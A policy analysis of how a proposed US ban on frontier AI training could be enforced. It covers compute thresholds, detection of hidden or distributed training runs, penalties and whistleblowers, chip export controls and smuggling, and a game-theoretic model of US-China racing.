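All three rows assume that chips run at 40% of their top speed. Chips may fall further short of that speed at low precision, so a real Rubin site would probably need between 41 and 181 megawatts.

Outsiders can find a 400-megawatt site without special powers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. About 80% of the time, its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure. But it warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find.

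A government has better information about its own territory. The local utility knows who is drawing 41 megawatts, and Nvidia knows who has ordered 16,500 Rubin chips. An order that size would be conspicuous, since a Japanese national project is getting 27,500. Even at the H100's launch price of $34,000 per chip, it would cost more than $560 million.

A new company would therefore find it very hard to build such a site in secret, but an established one could hide the run in a data centre it already operates. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts for computing. The 41-megawatt run would use about 4% of that.

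The Sanders-Casar bill would temporarily halt training at 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the figure in this example. About 165 Rubin chips could reach the bill's limit in 100 days at 8-bit precision. They would fit in three racks and draw 0.4 megawatts, so officials could not detect them from satellite images or power bills. To enforce the limit, officials would need to know who owns almost every group of advanced chips in the country.

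### Better training methods

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI once estimated that the compute required halves about every eight months, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes two similar estimates. At this rate, the requirement would fall to an eighth in two years, and the run in the example would then take 36,000 H100s and 50 megawatts.

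Recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central figure of six-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of ten-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two-fold and fifty-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is at the top of the range. The differences are enormous after two years:

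| Fall in the compute needed | Rubin chips (8-bit) after two years | Power |
|---|---|---|
| By half every eight months | 2,100 | 5 MW |
| Six-fold a year | 460 | 1.1 MW |
| Ten-fold a year | 165 | 0.4 MW |
| Sixty-fold a year | 5 | 0.01 MW |

The higher rates probably overstate what someone could do under a ban. MIRI's figure is for matching an ability level that another developer has already reached, which is easier than going beyond it. Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the improvement to better data, some of it produced by stronger models. Under a ban, nobody could lawfully build a stronger model to produce such data.

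Some new methods also help mainly in large runs. In one experiment the essay describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3×10^16. If this is generally true, a government that stopped training runs from growing would also slow efficiency gains. But the experiments were tiny by frontier standards, and the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

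Even at the slowest rate in the table, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a lot of compute from the start.

### Ways around the limit

A developer could spread one training run over several sites. Chips normally exchange results every time they adjust the model, which requires very fast connections. With newer methods, sites share results less often. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents in this way, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) has tested a related system on its Gemma 4 models, and training continued after whole groups of chips failed, with no loss of performance. Google's aim is reliability, but a company could use the same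 kind of method to hide a run. It is still unclear whether this approach can keep up with the largest centralised runs, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) acknowledges.

Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so officials could trace chips and payments instead of looking for a single large data center. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that so few companies own large numbers of chips that the government could easily track their purchases. Cloud companies also record how much computing each customer uses. If they had to share those records, officials could spot a customer who rented a little from each of several providers to stay below a reporting limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends forensic accounting and a cap on the memory of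 unregistered clusters. The cap helps because each site usually has to hold a copy of the model.

A developer could also keep the main training run below the limit and improve the model afterwards. Anthropic has informally estimated that such improvements add a further three-fold gain in efficiency each year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Some come from additional training, which a law could count toward the limit. Others come from giving the model better tools or more time to work on each problem, which a limit on training would not cover. Regulators would have to test models again after release and watch for unusually heavy use. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study, that if dangerous results take a great deal of computing, they may be possible only at large sites that inspectors already monitor.

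As the New Carlisle example shows, a more basic problem is that a company could pass off a forbidden training run as ordinary service to customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late is probably busy with something else. The auditor learns nothing about the work itself, which protects trade secrets but also means the system can't distinguish a forbidden training run from answering a million customers' questions. Inspectors would need to compare the chips' activity with customer records and see the software that assigns work to the chips. Researchers are developing automatic ways to distinguish training from ordinary use, but Barnett says these still have to get beyond prototypes and withstand determined attackers.

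Published models are the hardest to control because thousands of people can keep copies. Even Moonshot's very large Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of about ten Rubin chips. Officials could make websites remove a model and could prosecute anyone caught training it beyond the limit, but they could not recall every copy. The practical answer is to stop developers from publishing dangerous models.

Even if a model was never published, it is hard to verify that it has been deleted, because developers save many copies during training and spread them over many machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The Sanders-Casar bill provides for the supervised destruction of any superintelligence, but supervisors could never be sure that they had destroyed the last copy, so reliable enforcement has to come before training.

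### Proof and penalties

Prosecutors would have an easier job if secret training were itself a crime. Belfield suggests that companies should have to notify the government before a frontier training run, and eventually show that it is acceptably safe and wait for approval. A court would then have to decide only whether a large run took place without permission, not whether the resulting model outperforms people. Prosecutors could show this with electricity bills, purchase orders and the data centre's logs, as long as the law required companies to keep them. Without those records, a defendant might claim that one large run was several unrelated small ones.

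Employees may be the best source of evidence. If 500 people know about an illegal project, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of them will report it that year. Congress could make reporting more likely by protecting and paying whistleblowers, as it already does for people who report securities fraud.

The penalty also has to be large compared with what a company could gain. The minimum fine in S. 2938 would be $100 million for a 100-day run. That is less than a fifth of what the chips in the Rubin example would cost, so a rich company might treat it as a business expense. Its executives could not treat the 20-year prison sentences in the Sanders-Casar bill that way. Dissolving a major AI company would be a heavier punishment still, but a government that relied on the company's products might hesitate to do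 it. Belfield's alternative is to deny advanced chips to companies that do not comply, which officials could do quickly and reverse later.

Under a capability ban, severe penalties could discourage developers from reporting accidental violations. A developer might find, after training, that its new model was more capable than expected and met the definition of superintelligence. Reporting this promptly would be safest for the public, but it could lead to a prison sentence. The law would need to protect people who quickly report such a system and stop using it.

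### When AI does the research

Whistleblowing is less effective when a project needs fewer people. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project within a year, the chance of exposure falls from 99% with 500 people to 18% with 20. AI is already taking over some of the work. Epoch AI examined the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found that contributors finished very demanding tasks on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

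Barnett thinks that a government wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would have to restrict research on more efficient training, perhaps by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly. Such monitoring is possible now because few people can advance frontier AI. It would achieve much less if a company could assign this research to thousands of copies of a model it was allowed to use.

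Automated researchers still need a lot of chips to run and to test their ideas, so they do not escape detection entirely. Epoch AI has also published an argument that the difficulty of dividing work among millions of them and combining the results could limit progress. But if a ban let companies use their best existing models for any purpose, they could use those models to get around it. Legislators would probably have to restrict AI research by AI systems as well as large training runs, and inspectors would have to examine some of what the models were doing.

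### Military and intelligence programmes

The Sanders-Casar outline forbids any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence, but does not mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. American courts usually presume that "person" in a law does not include the federal government unless Congress makes that clear. So if Congress wanted the ban to bind the Pentagon, the law should name the Pentagon.

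The government would face strong pressure to do the opposite. Military agencies could argue that they need to understand what a rival might build, and they already have secure sites and cleared staff. But if they could train systems above the limit, they would be an obvious place for researchers from the closed commercial projects to work. The ban would then move frontier development into the government, where fewer outsiders could see it. The government might prefer this. S. 2938 would have officials consider nationalisation among the options for extreme cases, and Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier systems in a joint project.

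An exemption might be tolerable if it covered only defensive testing of existing systems and kept the compute limit that applies to everyone else. Inspectors with security clearances could count the chips at military sites and report to the intelligence committees in Congress. Foreign governments would have much less reason to believe the results, because they might be unable to check them. Barnett expects that states may refuse to open sensitive military data centres to foreign inspectors.

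### What state laws and resident evaluators already provide

Several states have begun to build parts of such a system, although none of them limits what companies may develop. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar one. All three laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident in California and Illinois, and 72 hours in New York. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. New York's legislators removed that protection before the bill became law, and CSIS calls the removal a missed opportunity. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028.

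These laws would give federal enforcers a list of the main developers and some protected witnesses. They would not help much in finding a company that wanted to stay hidden. The California and New York laws apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a well-funded start-up with no products would be exempt. None of the three laws makes cloud companies check what their customers are training. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required this, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

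The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The tests come after training, and the companies take part voluntarily.

Outside evaluators working inside the companies are closer to what a ban would need. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, which can publish their findings independently, although OpenAI can ask for delays. These evaluators could notice a large undeclared training run. But they work at only two companies, by invitation, and can't stop a run or seize records. Barnett recommends permanent government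 inspectors instead, modeled on those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American power plants.

### How long a limit would hold

If the ban kept its limit of 10^25 operations and aimed to prevent systems that would take 10^27 to train today, the limit would work until better methods had cut the computation needed a hundredfold. That would take about four and a half years if the requirement halved every eight months. It would take two years at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold cut each year, and between 14 months and more than six and a half years across Epoch's 80% range.

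A ban could lengthen these periods by slowing research and leaving developers no new models to distil, but AI systems that can do research could shorten them. A compute limit that Congress never revised would therefore probably restrain domestic developers for two to five years, provided that inspectors could monitor large data centres from the start. If companies could freely publish new training methods and use existing models to find more, even two years looks optimistic. Splitting training runs across many sites would weaken the limit more slowly, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that it could make frontier training hard to detect physically within a decade.

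The department could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would extend the ban to more universities and small companies, and the government would have to inspect many more places. Restrictions on publishing research would give the government more time, but they would face challenges in court as limits on free speech.

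## What chip controls could add abroad

A ban that stopped every developer in the United States would still leave laboratories in places like Beijing and Abu Dhabi free to continue. But they would need chips, and American companies design most of the best ones, so the US government could try to slow foreign development by deciding who may buy them. It has restricted sales to China since October 2022. Those restrictions were meant to keep the United States ahead rather than to stop AI development, but their results show how much chip controls can do.

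### Who makes an AI chip

No country makes leading AI chips entirely by itself.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD and Google, mostly with American design software | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Lithography (printing circuit patterns on silicon) | ASML of the Netherlands, the only seller of the most advanced machines | Older imported machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan | SMIC |
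| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | Chinese memory makers, some years behind |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) and server assembly | TSMC, then Taiwanese and American server makers | Many firms |

The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. Memory and packaging are scarce even for American buyers, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

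Refusing to sell chips abroad affects the data centres that foreign companies hope to open next year. Refusing to sell chipmaking machines holds back the factories whose chips might one day replace American ones, so it matters more in a ban meant to last.

### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

A chip can go from Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia without entering the United States. Ordinary American export law covers goods that leave the United States and American goods that move between foreign countries. Two rules extend it to foreign products. Under one, the *de minimis* rule, American controls apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually a quarter.

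The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover a product with no American parts. A product qualifies if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory is itself a product of that technology. TSMC uses American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, so its most advanced chips qualify. If the chip is also powerful enough and is going to a listed destination, the seller needs an American licence. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

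When the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its chip rules in November 2026, it kept a version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips that applies to every destination in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Congress would therefore not have to create a legal basis for worldwide limits. Factories would also have a practical reason to comply, because one that ignored the rule could lose American machines, spare parts and repairs.

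### The clause in the moratorium bill

Sanders's data-centre moratorium would use this power against almost every country. Its export clause bars sales of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. In the U.S. Senate text, the clause applies to anything that contains an integrated circuit. Coverage depends on how the item will be used, so the clause would cover an ordinary network switch bound for an AI data centre. It contains no licensing process or waiver.

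The clause might spread American labour and consumer standards, but it would not spread a ban. A foreign country would have to match only the laws that Congress would have to pass to lift the moratorium, on matters such as product review, jobs and electricity bills. It could adopt all of them, buy as many American chips as it liked and still train the most powerful model in the world, because the review is required before release, not before training.

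No country would qualify on the day of enactment, including the United States. Britain, Japan and Taiwan would be in the same position as China. China is closer than the United States on one point, since its regulators already review public generative-AI services before launch. The bill doesn't define "comparable" or explain how the Commerce Secretary should decide, so an official who wanted to allow chip sales could interpret the word loosely.

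*Section by Section* describes the clause as a ban on "US-origin" advanced chips, which is narrower than the text and might leave out chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The sponsors could settle this by naming the foreign direct product rule. The clause also doesn't cover chipmaking machines, because they aren't used in data centres. Existing controls on sales of those machines to China would continue, but other countries could still buy them.

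American chip companies would lose almost all their sales for AI data centres at once, because the moratorium would stop the construction and upgrading of these centres at home while the export clause closed nearly every market abroad. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025 and would spend 75% more in 2026, which comes to about $700 billion. Chips account for a large part of that spending. The Sanders-Casar superintelligence bill would do much less damage to chip companies, since their customers could still buy chips to run existing models.

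Allies might resist the moratorium bill's chip controls. The nearest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. Allies and industry protested the rule even though it treated close allies much better than the bill would, and the Trump administration soon dropped it. The Netherlands and Japan did agree in 2023 to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, but only to China and after long negotiations.

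Taiwan would probably obey an American order in the short run, because it depends on American machines and military support. But TSMC would lose most of its AI business because of laws that Taiwan had no part in writing. A clause exempting any country that has the same training limit and allows inspections to verify it would burden allies less and do more to stop frontier development.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

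The first rules, in October 2022, required licences for advanced chips going to China. A year later BIS widened them to close loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports. Nvidia had been selling China slower chips designed to fall just below the limits. From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if its data centre was elsewhere. BIS repeated this in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), presumably because some sellers were still unsure of the rule or claimed to be.

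President Trump's administration has both tightened and loosened chip controls. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, and three months later it promised to allow them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is stronger than the H20 and has the same processing power as the H100, with more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The seller must show that the sale won't divert factory capacity from American customers and that the buyer has adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

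The administration tightened the rules again in November 2026. That month Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had permission (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Beijing had already been discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H200. Yet a few days later Treasury Secretary Bessent said the government did not need further restrictions on older Nvidia chips (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

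A ban would need much steadier controls than these. A president with discretion over the controls could trade them for something else, as Trump has done. Congress could make them mandatory, but American negotiators would then have less to offer China in return for joining the ban.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

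*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher figure. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If they were all H100s, that would be about 1.1 million chips, or roughly 6% of the world's AI computing capacity. Newer chips do more computation with the same power, so the true share could be larger.

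Part of their evidence comes from public trade records. Taiwan records its exports by destination, while China records its imports by the country where they were made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China is therefore missing from Taiwan's exports to China but appears in China's imports from Taiwan. The Chinese figure is 75 times the Taiwanese one. Some of these servers are ordinary ones that are legal to sell, so the researchers use the average price to identify AI hardware. The goods that come through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server. The researchers put the value of this AI hardware at $11 billion or more for 2026.

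$11 billion would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. With the usual eight chips per server, that is 220,000 chips, which would draw roughly 300 to 450 megawatts. The public statistics for 2026 therefore account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must have come in earlier years or by routes that appear only in the firm's private data, which it sells to subscribers. The firm thinks the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

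If the high estimate is right, smugglers have moved about as many chips as Woodruff of Redwood Research thought they would need more than nine years to move. His conclusion about American companies can still hold, because a company that wanted to leave would have to remove chips from its own closely watched data centres, whereas smugglers can order new servers through many small dealers. But the estimate undermines any hope that export controls could keep the number of chips reaching a determined country close to zero.

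Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In a case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. That is about 1.5% of the $11 billion estimate for 2026.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. BIS had ruled that providing computing power over a network, like providing software online, was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore serve customers in countries to which the chips could not legally be shipped.

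BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November as a way to stop this, and it took effect four days later. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, which would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

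The rule adds together data centres that work as one over a network, to prevent a customer from splitting its order. It also applies if the owner changes the use after buying the chips. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also now need licences for advanced chips, though American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller reports the sale.

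Companies and banks reacted before BIS had punished anyone. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for such projects. The rule governs exports, however, so it doesn't obviously reach chips that stay in America. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

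This rule comes closest so far to what a ban would need, because it controls what foreign owners do with chips after buying them. A ban could allow foreign sales only if the buyer promises not to train above the limit. But sellers and data centres, which under the present rule only have to know who the customer is, would also have to know what the customer is computing, and that is hard to establish even inside the United States.

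### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would help detect smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

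Timing a chip's replies to a server can show that the chip is nearby, but it can't prove that the chip is far away. A slow reply might mean that someone has moved the chip or only that the network is busy. Companies would need servers in many places and would have trouble near borders. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Regulators would then know that it had stopped replying but not where it had gone, so they would have to treat silence as grounds for an inspection. If somebody extracted the chip's secret key, a computer in Singapore could reply on behalf of a chip in China.

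A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A chip in Malaysia would pass every test while it trained a model for a customer in Beijing. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would address both problems by requiring smaller cloud companies to use a tool that checks the identity and location of the people using its chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began a series of congressional hearings. The plan would depend on those companies to apply the tool honestly, and it would do nothing about chips already in China.

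### Did the controls hold China back?

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. At its annual conference in September 2026, the company said its next training chip would arrive three quarters early, but Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips. According to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese report, the company also cut its largest planned cluster of Ascend 960 chips from 15,488 to 4,096. An expert quoted there blames limited factory capacity and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also restricts.

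China appears to be very short of AI chips, based on a rough calculation. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, its main AI chip, in 2026. Each has about 80% of an H100's processing power, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s, less than 3% of the world's capacity. Huawei makes other AI chips, and there are other Chinese suppliers, but even twice that amount would be small next to what American companies are buying.

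Critics reply that the controls created the market Huawei is now filling. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says its chips outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects those two companies to dominate Chinese AI servers. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* think Chinese chips could reach a 90% share of that market. Chinese models have also stayed within months of the American frontier, partly because a shortage of chips pushed developers towards more efficient methods.

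But market share doesn't measure supply, since Huawei could have 90% of a market that receives only a fraction of the chips its customers want. China was also trying to make its own chips well before 2022, so the controls aren't the only reason for its progress. They probably did speed it up, by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

The narrow gap between American and Chinese models is weaker evidence against chip controls than it looks. Chinese developers trained their models on smuggled, rented and legally bought American chips as well as their own, and they could learn from American models. A ban would try to combine tight controls with a halt to American frontier development, and nobody has seen how well Chinese developers would do under those conditions.

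Both accounts can be right, because the shortage hurts China now and the new factories will help it later. Controls therefore add most to a ban that lasts a few years. Over a ban of ten or fifteen years, they would add less and less unless the restrictions on chipmaking machines held up much better than those on chips.

### What China can withhold

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and factory machinery. In October 2025 it announced controls that imitated the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value.

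This worked quickly. Under the Affiliates Rule, the United States had extended its own controls on 29 September to companies owned by listed foreign firms. It suspended the rule for a year, starting on 10 November. In exchange, China was to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

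The November 2026 rule on remote access has reopened the dispute. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on the rule. A week later, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The previous suspension lasted a year. The new one expires three weeks before foreign data centres with Chinese customers must have their American licences. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) describes the two presidents as eager to prevent another trade war, and gives 10 January as the deadline for extending their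 truce.

If a ban depended on chip controls, China could demand exceptions by making the same threat to withhold minerals. America's AI companies would have less to lose from a mineral shortage once they had stopped expanding, but its carmakers and arms manufacturers would have just as much to lose as before. The US government could prepare by stockpiling minerals and paying for refineries outside China. Refineries take years to build, so it would have to start well before the ban.

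### How long the leverage would last

Foreign companies accept American conditions on chips because they have no equally good supplier. A ban would gradually weaken this American leverage. Nvidia funds new designs from its sales, and TSMC and ASML expand because they expect American technology companies to keep buying. If orders collapsed, foreign suppliers would lose a major reason to stay on good terms with the US government, although they would still depend on American machines and software for some years. Governments that had just lost their supply of AI chips would have a strong reason to pay for replacements.

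SETN reports that Huawei can't meet demand inside China and has no capacity to expand abroad in the near future. A new laboratory in the Gulf or Europe therefore could not simply switch to Chinese chips if the United States cut off its chip supply in 2027, though it might be able to by the early 2030s.

If the shares that Epoch AI counted in 2025 still hold, about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity is already outside both the United States and China. That would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^27 operations in 17 days if someone could use them all together. The chips are in many places and have many owners, including some American companies that would have to obey a ban. Still, a single government would need only a small part of them to exceed a limit of 10^25 operations. New controls would keep this stock from growing quickly but could not remove the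 chips already abroad.

A government that wanted to preserve its leverage would let chip companies keep selling hardware for running permitted models, both at home and to countries that accepted the training limit. The companies would keep their revenue, and foreign buyers would risk losing their supply if they broke the rules. But the same chips can also train new models, so inspectors would have more hardware to monitor each year.

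## How rival states would respond

Chip controls can slow a rival's AI development, but the rival's government still decides whether to continue. If the United States banned frontier development, China could stop too, carry on as before, or speed up to take the lead. Its choice would depend on how dangerous its leaders think AI is and how much they expect to gain by being ahead.

### A simple model

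The model below is an illustration with made-up numbers. It has two governments, the American and the Chinese, and each can race or stop.

- If both stop, each scores zero.
- If both race, a disaster happens with probability *p* and costs each country *D*.
- If only one races, the probability falls to *q*, because a developer with no close competitor can take more care.
- A country that stops alone also loses *C* by falling behind, and a country that races alone gains *B*.

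Suppose the American government is sure that China will race. If America races too, it loses *pD* on average, and if it stops, it loses *qD* + *C*. So America does better to stop alone when (*p* − *q*)*D* > *C*. Once America has stopped, China can gain *B* by carrying on but loses *qD* on average, so it stops as well when *qD* > *B*.

Let *D* = 1000, *C* = 30 and *B* = 60. The scores then depend on the two probabilities:

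| Outcome | High risk (*p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.05) | Low risk (*p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 each | 0 each |
| Both race | −100 each | −20 each |
| Only China races | America −80, China +10 | America −45, China +45 |

When the risk is high, an American halt lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points. That adds 50 to America's score, while falling behind subtracts 30, so America should stop even though China won't. China continues because leading adds 60 to its score and the risk subtracts only 50. China also gains far more from the American ban, which raises its score by 110 and America's by 20.

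When the risk is low, the halt lowers the chance of disaster by only half a percentage point, which is worth 5. America does better if it keeps racing, although both countries would be better off if both stopped.

Given these costs, America should stop alone if that cuts the risk by more than three percentage points, and China will follow if it thinks its own project is more than 6% likely to end in disaster. China's decision depends only on Beijing's own estimate. An American law might influence that estimate, but evidence that worries Chinese officials directly would probably influence it more.

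### What kind of game it is

The two conditions give four possible games:

| | China would carry on after an American halt | China would stop after an American halt |
|---|---|---|
| **America does better to race if China races** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| **America does better to stop even if China races** | Chicken | Both stop without an agreement |

The low-risk example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the usual argument for racing, which they say has this structure. They also warn against reading much into the exact scores in such models, since only the ranking of the outcomes matters.

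The high-risk example is a game of chicken. Each country wants the other to give way, but would rather give way itself than have both countries race. The danger is that both hold out too long.

In a stag hunt, each country wants to stop if the other does and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, so any hunter who doubts the others chases a hare instead. The model becomes a stag hunt if *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.08. A Chinese project would then be nearly as dangerous alone as in a race, so China would not want to continue alone, but America would gain too little safety from stopping first.

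A conditional ban works better in some of these games than in others. In a stag hunt, inspections only have to reassure both sides, because neither wants to cheat. In the low-risk prisoner's dilemma, China would agree to a joint halt (0 is better than −20) but could score 45 by secretly breaking it. If America resumed racing whenever it caught China cheating, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 69% to deter cheating. In chicken, China may refuse the offer because it expects America to stop anyway.

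The model leaves out a lot. Governments can change their minds, and falling behind for six months does less harm than falling behind for ten years, so a short trial halt is easier to justify than a permanent one. The two countries may also disagree about every number in it.

### Where the danger of a race comes from

The model assumes that racing makes disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) explains why it might. In that paper's model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. More teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

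That first result counts somewhat in favour of a national ban, which removes several leading teams at once. But the remaining Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others) also compete with each other. If that competition is fierce enough, *q* could stay close to *p*, and America would give up its lead for little extra safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it exposed the player to a growing risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers conclude that fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour, early habits and players' attitudes to risk all contributed to unsafe choices.

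If governments behave like the players, a halt by the leading country would ease the pressure on the follower. It would also put that pressure on the country that stopped, whose politicians would watch the rival catch up and might hastily repeal the ban. But the players risked only their own payoffs, whereas an AI disaster could also harm people who had no part in the decision.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

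A ban would mean the United States giving up its lead over China, and estimates of that lead vary with the test. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier of its index in that period was American. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in its own technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

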